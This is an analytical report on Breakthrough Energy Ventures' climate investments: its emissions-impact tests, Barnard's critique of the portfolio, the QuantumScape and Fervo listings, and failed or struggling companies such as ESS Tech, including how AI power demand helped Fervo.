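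Of BEV's four omissions, the guidance handles timing best and the chance of success worst. Potential impact usually runs to 2040 or 2050, and planned impact covers the seven to ten years of a business plan. But the basic equation has no term for failure, and the guidance calculates potential impact by assuming that the technology takes over its whole "obtainable" market, the part it could realistically win. Climate Investment assumes that the technology takes over the usually larger "addressable" market, which includes every customer the product could serve.

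Project Frame's guidance compares a clean product with the one it would replace, such as a clean cement with ordinary cement. It has no set method for working out whether the clean product would have reached the market without a particular investor. Project Frame asks investors to give a thoughtful explanation instead, and admits that the topic is among the most debated in the field.

Under the guidance, investors can choose whether to split the credit for emissions cuts. BCG's *Measuring and Maximizing Climate Impact Investment* discusses whether an investor with a 20% stake should claim 20% of a company's cuts or all of them. Investors disagree, and BCG describes a framework that divides the cuts by ownership to avoid double counting. BEV's companies have raised about ten dollars from other sources for every dollar BEV put in, so dividing the cuts by money invested would give BEV roughly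 9% of them.

Suppliers and customers can also claim the same tonne. Prime Coalition backed Lilac Solutions, a lithium extraction company, after estimating that it could cut emissions by at least a gigaton by 2050, and BEV led a later $20 million round. Lilac's lithium cuts emissions only once it is in a battery and the battery is in a car, and the battery maker and the carmaker could each count the whole saving too. If the gigaton is a total over thirty years, it averages only about 33 million tonnes a year, a fifteenth of BEV's threshold. BEV may have expected Lilac to grow much larger or used a different method.

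### Potential cuts and measured cuts

By 2023 BEV had invested nearly $2 billion in over 100 companies, but Breakthrough Energy wrote that it was still too early to measure how much these companies had cut emissions. It planned to include those figures in later reports.

Its report for 2024 gave results for some companies, including CarbonCure, one of the more advanced, which had customers in more than two dozen countries. CarbonCure was approaching half a million tonnes of CO2 saved in total, from more than seven million truckloads of concrete, or about 70 kilograms a truckload. Nearly two million of the truckloads came in the latest year, so at the same rate CarbonCure was saving around 140,000 tonnes a year, or 0.03% of the half-gigaton threshold.

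The 2026 letter to investors contains no emissions figure, and no measured total for the portfolio seems to be public, ten years after BEV's launch. Companies that are still building their first plants have probably cut close to zero emissions, and it would be unfair to expect more. But BEV could publish the realised cuts of companies that already sell products, along with the market share and start date it assumed for each investment. Outsiders need this information to judge whether its estimates of potential cuts were accurate.

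Breakthrough Energy has been more precise about Catalyst, its fund for first commercial-scale plants. *ECTF Detailed Methodology* (2023), which the research firm Rhodium Group developed with Breakthrough Energy, defines one measure for the fall in a technology's extra cost and another for the future emissions cuts that an investment causes. Both are forecasts, but the second is meant to estimate what the investment itself changes.

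### Winning without a green premium

BEV's second test is that a clean product's "green premium", its extra cost over the polluting product it replaces, must eventually disappear. Breakthrough Energy told investors in 2026 it backs technologies that will compete on cost and performance, without permanent premiums or subsidies.

Toone argued for this in a 2024 interview with Jason Bordoff of Columbia University. Electricity from coal costs about $100 per megawatt-hour. If someone offers a developing country clean and equally reliable power for $200, Toone said, it will burn coal and gas, as rich countries did. Most of the growth in energy demand will come from these countries, so a technology that only rich customers can afford won't cut emissions by much. Coal power emits roughly a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so buyers of the $200 power would pay about $100 extra for each tonne avoided.

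The premium also affects the half-gigaton test because it largely determines market share. A clean cement that costs twice as much as ordinary cement might sell to a few governments and technology companies, but it won't win 21% of the world market. The premium test therefore makes the market share estimate, the weakest number in the half-gigaton test, more credible.

A company doesn't have to meet the cost target when BEV invests. *Breaking Through*, a Breakthrough Energy newsletter from April 2026, sorts the technologies the organization supports by cost. Some are already cheaper than the polluting product, some cost about the same, and the rest cost more, though the gap is shrinking. For example, aviation fuel made from captured CO2 and clean hydrogen still costs more than ordinary jet fuel, and the airlines that buy it are partly paying for an early claim on supply.

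It is hard to predict whether a premium will fall, and BEV's work on fusion illustrates how it tries. In a technical report for investors, BEV considered whether fusion would matter if it worked and whether it would be economically feasible. Breakthrough Energy summarised the answer to the first question as an obvious yes and the answer to the second as "Perhaps". The analysts assumed that a reactor would eventually cost somewhere between today's price and the price of its raw materials, which is a very wide range. They then looked at whether a new way of making superconducting magnets could shrink the reactor to a fiftieth of its size.

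Even a company that does everything right may struggle. In *Cutting through the climate tech hype and looking for profit* (Rathi, 2024), Toone says seven years of investing taught him that a company can spend up to ten years and $400 million on a technology, then need another billion for its first full-scale plant. Commodity buyers, he says, respond by asking whether the company can make the product 5% cheaper than they do.

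### Do returns equal impact?

Cabot's 2023 slides on BEV contain the line "Returns = Impact". The line appears as a question on a later slide, so BEV seems to have been testing the idea. The reasoning is that if a clean product wins on price, each sale earns money and also replaces something that pollutes, so profits and emissions cuts grow together and the managers don't have to trade one for the other.

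LuxWall, which makes vacuum-insulated windows, fits this well. Gates wrote in Breakthrough Energy's 2024 report that Siemens would recover the cost of the windows in five to eight years without subsidy. That is a simple return of 12 to 20% a year. Siemens therefore has a financial reason to buy more of these windows, whatever it thinks about the climate, and each one saves energy.

Removing CO2 from the air is the clearest example of something that could be very valuable for the climate but gives the buyer nothing to use. Toone told Rathi that machines that verifiably capture and store CO2 cost $500 to $1,000 a tonne. Spreading the mineral olivine on beaches costs about $10 a tonne, and fertilising the ocean with iron costs pennies, but the amount of CO2 these methods remove is harder to prove. At $500 a tonne, removing half a gigaton a year would cost $250 billion. Toone saw no evidence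 that society would pay even $100 a tonne, and asked how he could invest without knowing what price a company had to reach.

He was more confident about selling captured CO2 as a raw material for fuels and plastics. BEV has invested in carbon removal anyway, so it doesn't apply the cost test mechanically. It may be betting that governments will create a market.

A product can also cut emissions widely without earning its investors much. The cuts depend on how many units people use, whoever makes them, while returns depend on the profit per unit and on who owns the company. The cheap Chinese solar panels that ruined many investors in the first clean technology boom were excellent for the climate. Similarly, a BEV company could prove that a new cement works, and larger competitors could then copy it and sell it at almost no profit. The idea that "returns equal impact" is therefore reasonable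 for judging which products can spread, but poor for predicting who will make money from them.

### Barnard's review of the portfolio

Michael Barnard, an energy strategy consultant, rated every company in the portfolio thumbs up, down or sideways in CleanTechnica's *Breakthrough Energy Ventures Has Bad Investment Theses Therefore Bad Investments* (2024). To get a thumbs up, a company needed workable technology, a sensible business model, the ability to grow, a real effect on emissions and a good fit with venture capital. Barnard put the results at 52% sensible, about 10% doubtful and 38% misguided in *Breakthrough Energy Venture's Wilted Garden Of Climate Investments*, a podcast discussion with the clean energy investors Laurent Segalen and Gerard Reid.

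Barnard approved of about 51 companies, including Boston Metal, the mineral exploration company KoBold and the geothermal company Fervo. He rejected all three fusion companies he counted and six of seven in carbon capture, and he harshly criticized meat substitutes and a new kind of wind turbine. Barnard thinks BEV's founders formed their views around 2000, when nuclear power looked like the only way to replace fossil fuels, and never adjusted to cheap wind and solar power. He would rather fund small improvements inside established industries, such as a 2% improvement to part of a wind turbine, which manufacturers could repeat across hundreds of thousands of turbines.

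This directly challenges the half-gigaton test. A small improvement to a product that already sells widely might avoid more emissions than a new product that never sells. Barnard objects to fusion mainly on cost and time, which the test doesn't cover.

The percentages deserve less weight than the argument, because they are one person's judgement and include no estimate of how likely each company is to succeed. Barnard wrote that he needed about an hour to find the flaws in one storage company's idea, while BEV's staff could study a company for months and see its private data. He also included a few investments that weren't BEV's, such as Gates's nuclear company TerraPower. His dollar figures cover all the money he could trace to each company from any source, so they don't show how much BEV itself invested in the companies he rejected.

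Barnard told Segalen and Reid that he was assessing the portfolio's value for the climate, not as an investment. Segalen pointed out that QuantumScape, a battery maker Barnard had approved, had by then lost most of its stock market value. Barnard also dismissed the sale of Carbon Engineering to the oil company Occidental, arguing that it was a success for investors but that the technology would mainly help to extract more oil. If he is right, that sale is another exception to "returns equal impact".

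Segalen and Reid partly defended BEV. The programme notes, *Bill Gates and Energy (2/2)*, call it "probably the least bad, or best of them all". Reid said that many of the businesses it backed couldn't have raised money a few years earlier, though he found one or two of the investments laughable. Segalen thought that BEV invested too often, about once a month, and joked that it had given up being selective. But he said that other rich technology investors had made the same mistakes, and he excused BEV because the job is hard.

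Reid's point also weakens Barnard's suggestion that a billion dollars would have done more good in a wind farm. Ordinary investors already pay for wind farms, so BEV's billion might have changed little. Barnard's best reply is that BEV influences where others invest. When Gates backs a bad idea, other investors and governments may follow, and the cost is then much larger than BEV's stake. BEV often cites the money its companies raise from others as a success, so by the same reasoning it is partly responsible when that money is wasted.

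Later events have supported Barnard's approval of Fervo. The company secured $421 million in financing for its Cape Station geothermal project, according to Breakthrough Energy's April 2026 newsletter, and has customers under contract. His main objection, that fusion would arrive late and cost too much, remains open. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best known of BEV's fusion companies, was still building in 2026, and only a working power plant with a known electricity price can settle the question.

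## Companies that reached the stock market or large-scale production

By October 2018, less than two years after its launch, BEV had invested in nine companies and committed about 10% of its first fund to them, according to ImpactAlpha. That is around $11 million each. Two of the nine, the battery developer QuantumScape and the geothermal company Fervo Energy, have since listed on the stock market. Their filings are the best public evidence of how long BEV waits for a return on its investments. Others, such as Form Energy and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, are building plants or running factories but remain private.

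### How an early investor gets paid

In an ordinary listing, or initial public offering (IPO), banks called underwriters sell a company's shares to the public for the first time. Most of these shares are usually new, so most of the money goes to the company and not to its early investors. Fervo's offering consisted entirely of new shares. Buyers paid $27 per share, of which the underwriters kept $1.62, or 6%, and Fervo received the rest, so BEV received nothing from the offering. A listing gives an early investor a market price and a place to sell, but no cash until it sells its shares.

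A startup can also list by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell with no business of its own. The shell's founders list it on the stock market, usually at $10 a share, and then look for a private company to merge with. The startup's owners swap their shares for shares in the listed, merged company, and the startup gets whatever cash the shell's investors don't withdraw. A SPAC merger usually takes less time than an IPO. In 2020 it also let a company promote itself with forecasts of sales years away, which suited startups with no revenue.

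In a trade sale, another company buys the startup and pays all its shareholders at once, often in cash. Few startups from the first clean technology boom were sold this way on good terms. The best-known recent example is Occidental's purchase of Carbon Engineering, a company Gates had personally backed before BEV existed. QuantumScape and Fervo both went public instead.

An early investor can also sell private shares to another investor, in what is called a secondary sale. The buyer usually wants a discount because the shares will be just as hard to resell. The company can also often block the deal. A fund that reaches its deadline still holding shares in private companies may have no better choice.

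After a listing, early investors usually have to wait again before selling, because the underwriters ask them to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a fixed period, typically 180 days. Fervo sold 70 million shares to the public while existing investors held another 206 million of the same class, so the price would probably have collapsed if they had all tried to sell in the first week. Even after the lock-up ends, US rules restrict investors with enough influence to count as "affiliates". In any three months, an affiliate may sell only 1% of the company's shares or one average week's trading volume, whichever is larger. At 1% a quarter, a holder with 5% of a company needs more than a year to sell out.

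### QuantumScape

QuantumScape, a Californian company founded in 2010, is developing a solid-state battery for electric cars. A solid ceramic layer separates the battery's two sides, which lets the company use lithium metal instead of the usual carbon. The company hopes its batteries will store more energy, charge faster and be less likely to catch fire.

BEV invested in QuantumScape late, in 2018. By then the company already had $100 million from Volkswagen and money from Kleiner Perkins and Khosla Ventures, according to Greentech Media. Two of BEV's first directors, John Doerr and Vinod Khosla, therefore already had an interest in the company through their firms.

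Two years later, investors were eager to buy anything connected with electric cars. *Bill Gates–backed EV battery startup to go public* (Pressman, 2020) reported that QuantumScape would merge with Kensington Capital Acquisition, a SPAC, and raise $1 billion. The merger closed on 25 November 2020. The share price then rose and fell very quickly.

| Date | Price per share |
|---|---|
| Usual SPAC price | $10 |
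| 31 December 2020 | About $84 |
| 4 January 2021 | About $50 |
| 3 May 2021 | $35.26 |
| August 2023 (sale of new shares) | $8.00 |
| July 2026 | $5.59 |

The 41% fall on 4 January has two likely causes. Glancy Law's *QuantumScape Corporation*, a notice from a law firm looking for shareholders to lead a lawsuit, attributes the fall to an article published that day, which claimed that the battery would last only 260 charging cycles, or about 75,000 miles of aggressive driving. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had also cleared a huge block of existing shares for resale on 31 December, and investors may have expected heavy selling. QuantumScape tried to reassure them the day after the fall. Its *Note to Investors Regarding Our Recent Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2021) explained that the company had issued no new shares and that lock-ups still covered most of the block.

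QuantumScape's *Prospectus* of May 2021 lists the holders of those shares. Volkswagen had 71 million, Khosla Ventures 35 million and Kleiner Perkins 20 million. BEV isn't on the list, and it is unclear how large its stake is or whether it has sold.

Lock-ups covered about 245 million of the 306 million shares in QuantumScape's prospectus, so most early investors could not sell at the December peak. An investor who sold at the early May 2021 price got about $35 a share. One who held on had shares worth $5.59 in July 2026, about a sixth as much, according to the broker Webull (2026). QuantumScape's *Prospectus Supplement* (2023) records that the company sold 37.5 million new shares at $8 in August 2023. A twenty-year fund is under no pressure to sell after a listing, and here that freedom could have cost its investors most of their gain.

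QuantumScape's battery is still some way from mass production. In 2021, the company planned to begin producing enough prototype cells in 2023 for hundreds of test cars, and then to build a large factory with Volkswagen. In mid-2026, it was still increasing output on a pilot line and expected an adjusted loss of $250 million to $275 million for the year. Its agreement with Volkswagen's battery business now sets milestones for licensing the technology. One of BEV's quickest routes to an exit was therefore a company with no product on sale, and the investors who bought its shares in 2020 were left waiting for one. ESS Tech, another battery company that BEV backed, listed through a SPAC in 2021.

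### Fervo Energy

Fervo drills for heat much as shale companies drill for gas. At Cape Station in Utah, it drills about 3 kilometres down, turns the drill sideways for another 2.3 kilometres, and fractures the rock with high-pressure water. Water circulates through the cracks and comes up at more than 200°C, and its heat drives the turbines. Older geothermal plants need a natural underground reservoir, which few places have.

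Fervo started in 2017, and MIT Technology Review reported BEV's investment in 2018. Its pilot plant in Nevada came online in 2023, and the company listed in May 2026. Strong demand pushed the final price to $27, above the advertised range of $25 to $26, according to Axios' *Fervo prices above range at $27, raises $1.89B* (2026). Fervo later put the total raised at $2.2 billion, presumably because the underwriters used their option to buy 10.5 million more shares. The shares closed their first day at $36.54, valuing the company at $10.4 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Geothermal Firm Fervo Soars 35% After $1.89 Billion IPO* (2026).

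According to Fervo Energy's prospectus for the listing, BEV held 14.1 million shares, or 6.8% of the main class before the offering and 5.1% after it. Devon Energy, an oil and gas company, and the investment firms Capricorn and DCVC each held more. John Arnold, one of BEV's first directors, controlled another 12.8 million shares through his own firm.

Two BEV funds own the stake. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, LLC, apparently the original fund, has 11.5 million shares. Select, the later fund for more mature companies, has 2.6 million, which it bought for $7.5 million in December 2024 and another $17.5 million a year later. The table shows what investors paid for Fervo's shares over time. It adjusts the earlier prices for a 2026 reverse split, which turned each old share into 0.7194 of a new one.

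| Date | Price per share |
|---|---|
| February 2024, private round | $3.52 |
| December 2024, private round (Select buys) | $7.34 |
| December 2025, private round (Select buys) | $11.36 |
| 12 May 2026, listing price | $27.00 |
| 13 May 2026, first-day close | $36.54 |
| Late September 2026 | About $17.50 |
| Early October 2026 | About $14.60 |

BEV's whole stake was worth $380 million at the listing price, $514 million at the end of the first day and about $205 million in early October. At the October price, the shares Select bought for $25 million were still worth about $37 million, and the original fund's shares were worth about $168 million. The prospectus lists large shareholders' purchases only from 2024, so it doesn't show what the original fund paid. But BEV's first nine commitments averaged $11 million, so the fund has probably made a large gain on paper, even if it bought more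 shares in later rounds.

BEV almost certainly could not sell at the May prices, because lock-ups covered about 99% of the existing shares and the standard 180-day period ran until 8 November. By late September, Fervo's market value had fallen to about $5 billion (Blum, 2026, *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid*). On 6 October the investigative research firm Morpheus published a critical report. The shares then closed 46% below the listing price, according to Hagens Berman's *Fervo Energy Company (FRVO) Scrutinized in New Report Questioning Geothermal Narrative* (2026). Hagens Berman, a law firm that sues companies on behalf of shareholders, has a reason to stress the loss, but the size of the fall fits Blum's figure.

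Fervo's shares rose 26.1% on 9 November, the first trading day after the lock-up ended, according to EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026). Share prices often fall when a lock-up ends. A 26.1% rise from the October price would put Fervo's shares at about $18, still a third below the listing price. It is unclear whether BEV has sold any shares since it became free to do so.

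The shares fell even though Fervo was meeting its targets. Cape Station first supplied the grid on 24 September. According to Fervo Energy, it began commercial operation on 30 September, a day ahead of its contract date, with a net output of 33 megawatts. Two more units should bring the first phase to about 100 megawatts by January 2027, and Fervo expects to finish another 400 megawatts in 2028. The plant generated 726 megawatt-hours in September, according to US government statistics cited in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?* (Barnard, 2026). That equals about 22 hours at full power, far too little to show how the wells will perform over decades.

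The main doubt is about cost. Latitude Media reported that Fervo's estimate for building a plant fell from $7,000 per kilowatt in December 2025 to $5,500 for the second phase of Cape Station. The company hopes to reach $3,000 within five to ten years. An efficient gas plant cost an average of $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, although its owner also has to keep buying gas. Fervo's chief executive, Tim Latimer, told Fortune (2026) that $5,500 would make Fervo's power the cheapest of any kind, with or without tax credits. Barnard, who approved of Fervo in his 2024 review of BEV's portfolio, still accepts that the technology works but thinks competitive lifetime costs "remain to be demonstrated". Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* also names high costs as a barrier for the industry.

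At $5,500 per kilowatt, Fervo's 400-megawatt second phase would cost $2.2 billion, about as much as its listing raised. Fervo went public because it needed money to build plants, and for a company like this, a listing is often another funding round.

### Companies that are still private

Form Energy makes iron-air batteries, which release electricity as iron rusts and store it by turning the rust back into iron. They can supply power for several days, while lithium-ion batteries last several hours. S&P Global (2025) reports that by October 2025, seven years after BEV's first investment, the company had raised more than $1.2 billion from at least two dozen investors, including the fund manager T. Rowe Price and the turbine maker GE Vernova. Raising that much has probably shrunk BEV's original stake a lot.

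In a 2026 letter to investors, published by Breakthrough Energy, Guidero describes Form as manufacturing "at industrial scale". Guidero also lists Commonwealth Fusion Systems, KoBold Metals and Pivot Bio among companies that have moved from concept to construction, and adds, "These are not prototypes." The letter is meant to impress investors and contains no sales figures, and the description fits some of the companies better than others.

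Pivot Bio already sells microbes that live on crop roots and supply the plants with nitrogen, so farmers can use less synthetic fertiliser.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at MIT, is building Sparc, an experimental machine meant to show that its design can release more energy from fusion than it uses. Even if Sparc works, the company must build a power plant before it can sell electricity. KoBold uses software to search geological data for deposits of copper, lithium and other metals. It can make discoveries quickly, but a discovery earns money only when someone builds a mine or buys the rights.

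Two other BEV companies have made progress more recently. Guidero (2026) reported in *Field Note* that Redwood Materials, which recycles batteries and reuses old ones to store electricity, closed a $425 million funding round in early 2026. Rondo makes a "heat battery" that turns renewable electricity into steam for factories. It has begun building a 100-megawatt-hour one at the chemical company Covestro's site in Brunsbüttel, Germany.

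Nobody can look up the current value of BEV's stakes in these companies. A private company's valuation is the share price in its latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares, and it can be badly wrong. In December 2025 Fervo's investors paid 42% of what the public paid five months later. QuantumScape's price in December 2020, by contrast, was too high. Neither the fund nor the buyer normally has to announce a private sale, so BEV could have sold some of its shares in Form or Commonwealth Fusion without outsiders knowing.

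### The wait compared with a ten-year fund

A ten-year fund that opened on the day BEV launched would end on 12 December 2026. By then, BEV will have held its shares in the companies in the table for about eight years, unless it has sold them.

| Company | BEV invested | Time until listing | Product in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantumScape | 2018 | 2 years | Cells from a pilot line |
| Fervo | 2018 | 7½ years | First 33 megawatts of a much larger plant |
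| Form | 2018 | Still private | Batteries from a factory |
| Commonwealth Fusion | 2018 | Still private | Experimental machine under construction |
| Pivot Bio | 2018 | Still private | Microbes on sale to farmers |

The ten-year fund would have had plenty of time to sell QuantumScape. It could also have sold Fervo, but only in the five weeks between the end of the lock-up and the fund's deadline. That would have meant selling millions of shares while they probably still traded well below the listing price and before the first phase of Cape Station was complete. The fund would still have held Form, Commonwealth Fusion and Pivot Bio at year ten, so its managers would have had to ask for an extension, find private buyers or move the companies into a continuation fund.

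BEV also had the advantage of being a young fund when it invested. A ten-year fund that was already four years old in 2018 would have expired in 2024, when new Fervo shares cost between $3.52 and $7.34, or 13 to 27% of the listing price. The two one-year extensions that Barrot found to be typical would have let such a fund run until 2026, if its investors had agreed.

But a fund did not need a twenty-year life to back Fervo. DCVC and another venture firm, Congruent, bought shares in the same private rounds as BEV, partly through funds called DCVC Climate Select and Congruent Continuity Fund, which appear to serve the same purpose as BEV's Select fund. Capricorn held more than twice as many shares as BEV. Other investors evidently found ways to be patient, and BEV's long life may have helped Fervo less than the size of the later investments.

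Commonwealth Fusion is a stronger case for a twenty-year fund. An investor who entered in 2018 has waited eight years for a machine that will not sell electricity. The company's first power plant will come later still, and a fund with little time left might have to sell just before finding out whether it works. But new investors who believe in the company can buy out early ones at any stage, so the first investors do not always have to wait until development is finished.

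### How much AI data centres helped

When BEV launched in 2016, US electricity demand had barely grown for a decade. Ten years later, companies that run AI systems are looking for power wherever they can find it. They prefer power that is available day and night, so geothermal plants and multi-day batteries suit them well.

Fervo centred its pitch to investors on this. Latimer refers to a "global AI race" in the second sentence of his letter in the prospectus. Before the listing, a source told Axios that interest had surged because of AI power demand and because the Iran war had disrupted energy markets.

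Fervo's contracts show that AI's influence came late. By mid-2026 the company had binding agreements to sell 658 megawatts, worth $7.2 billion in future revenue, according to S&P Global. Southern California Edison, other Californian electricity suppliers and a Shell subsidiary had agreed to buy power from Cape Station. David Ulrey, a Fervo executive, said that much of the early contracting happened because California's utilities regulator required suppliers to buy energy with qualities like those of geothermal power. Google appears to have accounted for 115 megawatts, or about 17% of the total, through the Nevada utility NV Energy.

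That changed in August 2026, when Google agreed to buy the output of a 396-megawatt project at Cape Station, according to a filing by Fervo Energy (2026). If this comes on top of the earlier contracts, Google accounts for almost half of Fervo's sales. So California's rules helped Fervo get its first plant built, and demand from AI companies is funding much of its expansion. US tax policy also helped, because the 2025 law that cut short tax credits for wind and solar power left those for geothermal in place.

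AI's demand for power probably also raised the price at which Fervo could list. The company's market value still roughly halved between May and September, even though demand for power remained strong. Investors had presumably paid for growth that was still years away, as they had with QuantumScape.

A partner at Prelude Ventures, which owns shares in Form, told S&P Global that Form could change the power industry as utilities and technology companies compete to meet demand from AI. Guidero lists AI infrastructure as one of several causes of growing energy demand, alongside electrification, industrial expansion and rising prosperity. Pivot Bio's sales to farmers are unrelated to data centres, and QuantumScape listed during a boom in electric cars.

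BEV did not foresee either boom when it launched. A fund that can hold its companies for twenty years is more likely to own one that benefits when a boom arrives. But BEV's two best-known listings came near a peak in prices, and the shares had lost much of their value by the time most early investors could sell.

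## Companies that failed or lost most of their value

QuantumScape and Fervo disappointed people who bought their shares near the peak, but both are still in business. On 13 November 2026, the Oregon battery maker ESS Tech closed, dismissed its remaining staff and filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, according to Focal News' *ESS Tech, Wilsonville battery maker once valued at $1B, files Chapter 7* (2026). In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a trustee sells the company's assets to pay its creditors, and shareholders, who are paid last, usually get nothing.

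### BEV's investment in ESS

ESS made flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. It used water with dissolved iron salts. Charging the battery deposits iron metal on an electrode, and discharging dissolves it again. Pumps keep the liquid moving. The ingredients are cheap, and ESS designed the battery to supply power for four to twelve hours.

BEV led a $30 million funding round for ESS Inc. in October 2019. The company was by then shipping to customers on four continents. It planned to automate its factory and gradually increase production to one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of batteries a year.

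Its plans grew much larger in May 2021, when it agreed to list through a SPAC. ESS Inc. (2021) expected the deal to bring in about $465 million, mainly to expand to 16 GWh of production across three continents. BEV bought more shares in the deal, as did SoftBank's energy company and the chemical maker BASF. But ESS Inc. had assumed that none of the SPAC's investors would withdraw their cash. When the merger closed in October, it received $308 million, about a third less than expected.

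Even so, the share price nearly tripled in two days to $23.80, which valued ESS at about $3.6 billion, according to S&P Global. ESS had no revenue that year. Reports of the bankruptcy give the peak value as "more than $1 billion", which is true but far below the actual figure.

BEV also received 2.5 million free shares, because existing owners were due more stock under the merger agreement if the average price over twenty trading days passed $12.50 and then $15. That brought its holding to 18.6 million shares in November 2021, according to the regulatory filing reproduced in FinancialReports' *ESS Tech, Inc. Director's Dealing 2021* (2021). This was about 12% of the company. At $18.75 a share, a price reached that month, the stake was worth about $348 million, more than a third of the size of BEV's first fund. BEV probably couldn't sell, since early investors in a SPAC merger usually sign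 a lock-up.

### Why ESS ran out of money

ESS had forecast revenue of up to $300 million by 2023. It sold $7.5 million of batteries that year, or 2.5% of the forecast. The figures below, rounded to the nearest million, come from the company's filings as compiled by EdgarTools.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Operating loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 61 |
| 2022 | 1 | 105 |
| 2023 | 8 | 86 |
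| 2024 | 6 | 90 |
| 2025 | 2 | 57 |

Over five years, ESS lost about $400 million from operations on about $17 million of sales. More orders alone would not have fixed this. In 2024 the company spent about $52 million making and delivering products that brought in $6 million. Some of that spending was presumably the fixed cost of a mostly idle factory, but ESS never showed that it could make a battery for less than customers would pay.

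In October 2023 S&P Global visited the factory, where ESS had installed its first fully automated production line. Eric Dresselhuys, then chief executive, thought the building could produce about 2 GWh a year, and the company was aiming for profitability within about a year. But sales fell, and by the end of 2024 operating losses since the listing had used up most of the $308 million.

In 2025 ESS warned US regulators that it would have to close the Wilsonville factory within three days unless it found emergency funding, as Oregon Business' *Struggles Mount For Two Oregon Green Tech Businesses* reported. Investors provided the money at the last minute. That August the shares traded at $1.74, down from $281.25 in November 2021, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Iron flow battery maker ESS Inc warns of survival battle*. The 2021 price is adjusted for a reverse split in August 2024, which turned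 every fifteen shares into one.

ESS found a prominent customer very late. The Arizona utility Salt River Project and Google agreed to test a 50 megawatt-hour system, with delivery planned for December 2027, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Flow battery startup ESS Tech Inc looks to acquisitions, big-name US partnerships*. At the production rate ESS promised investors in 2021, it would have made that much storage in little more than a day.

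Drew Buckley, a former investment banker, took over as chief executive in January 2026. He moved the company towards sodium-ion batteries, which resemble lithium-ion ones, using cells made by another firm. He also negotiated a merger that would have given ESS's shareholders 5 to 10% of a company worth about $515 million, a stake worth at least $26 million. That was about twice ESS's market value of $12 million in August 2026. Murray (2026) reported in *'Company wasn't ready in 2021'* that by then the shares cost $0.39 and ESS had told regulators there was "substantial doubt" that it could keep going for another year. ESS closed three months later.

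It is unclear how much BEV lost, because it may have sold some or all of its shares. ESS did not list it among the owners of more than 5% of the shares in March 2026, but BEV could have dropped off that list without selling anything. The reverse split would have turned its 18.6 million shares into 1.24 million, which was only 4.4% of the total because ESS had issued so many new shares. If BEV kept every share, its stake, once worth $348 million, was worth about $480,000 by August 2026.

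### Would more time have saved ESS?

Buckley blamed much of the company's trouble on impatience. He told Murray that in 2021 the battery worked well in the laboratory, where scientists and engineers watched over it, but was not ready for a utility to run without them. Having raised so much money, the company tried to finish developing the battery and sell it in volume at the same time. This gave engineers less chance to learn from one version before starting the next, and working faster cost more. Buckley planned to spend about 24 more months developing the iron battery, which he thought would be cheaper than trying to finish it in 12.

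Buckley had reasons to tell the story this way, since he was looking for a merger partner and the mistakes he described were mostly his predecessors'. But the accounts fit what he said. The operating loss rose from $61 million in 2021 to $105 million in 2022, the first full year after the listing. At the 2021 rate, $308 million would have lasted about five years.

If he was right about the 24 months, the battery would have been ready in 2028, nine years after BEV invested. A twenty-year fund could have waited that long. But ESS listed on the stock market two years after BEV's investment, and then depended on shareholders who expected sales. BEV supported the listing by buying more shares, so it can't put all the blame on impatient outsiders. It also couldn't have funded ESS alone, because ESS's loss for 2022 equaled a tenth of BEV's first fund.

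Barnard told Segalen and Reid that Wall Street used SPACs to exploit ordinary investors, and he did not hold BEV responsible for the lack of checks. That seems too generous to BEV in the case of ESS, because BEV had owned part of the company for two years and had ample opportunity to find out whether its battery was ready for mass production.

ESS might have failed even if it had moved more slowly. Lithium-ion batteries became much cheaper while it was developing its own battery, and Buckley admitted that no other battery technology had yet proved able to support a profitable business. Customers had also been disappointed so often that they wanted to see a new battery working before they ordered one. With more time, ESS would probably have built a better battery, but it is much less certain that enough customers would have bought it.

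### Four other companies in trouble

Less information is public about BEV's other troubled companies because they were private. Most of it comes from the companies' own announcements. BEV itself invested in all four cases below.

| Company | Product | Money raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Ox | Greenhouses run by robots | About $98 million, including a $53 million round led by BEV in 2021 | Cut nearly half its staff in November 2022 |
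| Our Next Energy | Batteries for cars and the grid | $25 million in a 2021 round led by BEV, then $300 million from a wider group in early 2023 | Cut about a quarter of its staff in November 2023 |
| CubicPV | Silicon wafers and solar cells | $103 million in 2023, on top of earlier rounds | Cancelled its planned US wafer factory in February 2024 |
| Motif FoodWorks | Ingredients for meat substitutes | About $345 million, starting with a $90 million round in 2019 that BEV joined | Closed in 2024 |

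CubicPV is the clearest case of a market disappearing. In late 2022, after Congress passed generous subsidies for making solar equipment in the United States, the company announced a factory to make 10 gigawatts a year of wafers, the thin slices of silicon used in solar cells. Just over a year later it dropped the plan, blaming a collapse in wafer prices and rising construction costs. Chinese factories were making far more wafers than the world needed, as they had with solar panels during the first clean technology boom. Waiting would not have helped the factory, which needed either much higher wafer prices or customers willing to pay extra for American wafers. Patience might matter more for CubicPV's other project, a new type of cell that combines silicon with a second material to get more electricity from the same sunlight.

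Our Next Energy, by contrast, lacked the money to build its first big plant, a battery factory in Michigan that would cost about $1.6 billion. Its $300 million round valued the company at more than $1 billion but would have covered less than a fifth of that. Nine months later it was cutting jobs, and its founder soon stepped down as chief executive. A longer deadline for BEV's fund does not close a gap of that size. The company needed a lender or a very large investor, and such investors are scarce.

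One of Motif's main products was a protein, made by yeast, that gives meat substitutes a meaty taste. US sales of plant-based meat were already slipping when Impossible Foods, which uses a similar protein in its burgers, sued Motif for patent infringement in 2022. The companies settled in 2024, and Impossible took over that part of Motif's business. Motif's product worked, so several more years of research would not have solved the weak demand or the patent dispute. Motif might have survived by spending slowly until demand recovered, but a company that has raised $345 million can't easily do that, and demand may never recover.

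Iron Ox probably belongs with the companies whose technology worked but cost too much. It grew and sold vegetables with the help of robots, but lettuce is cheap, and the savings on labour and water have to pay for the robots. The company didn't publish its costs, so this is an inference. Cheaper robots might eventually make such greenhouses profitable, which makes Iron Ox a better candidate for patient investment than Motif.

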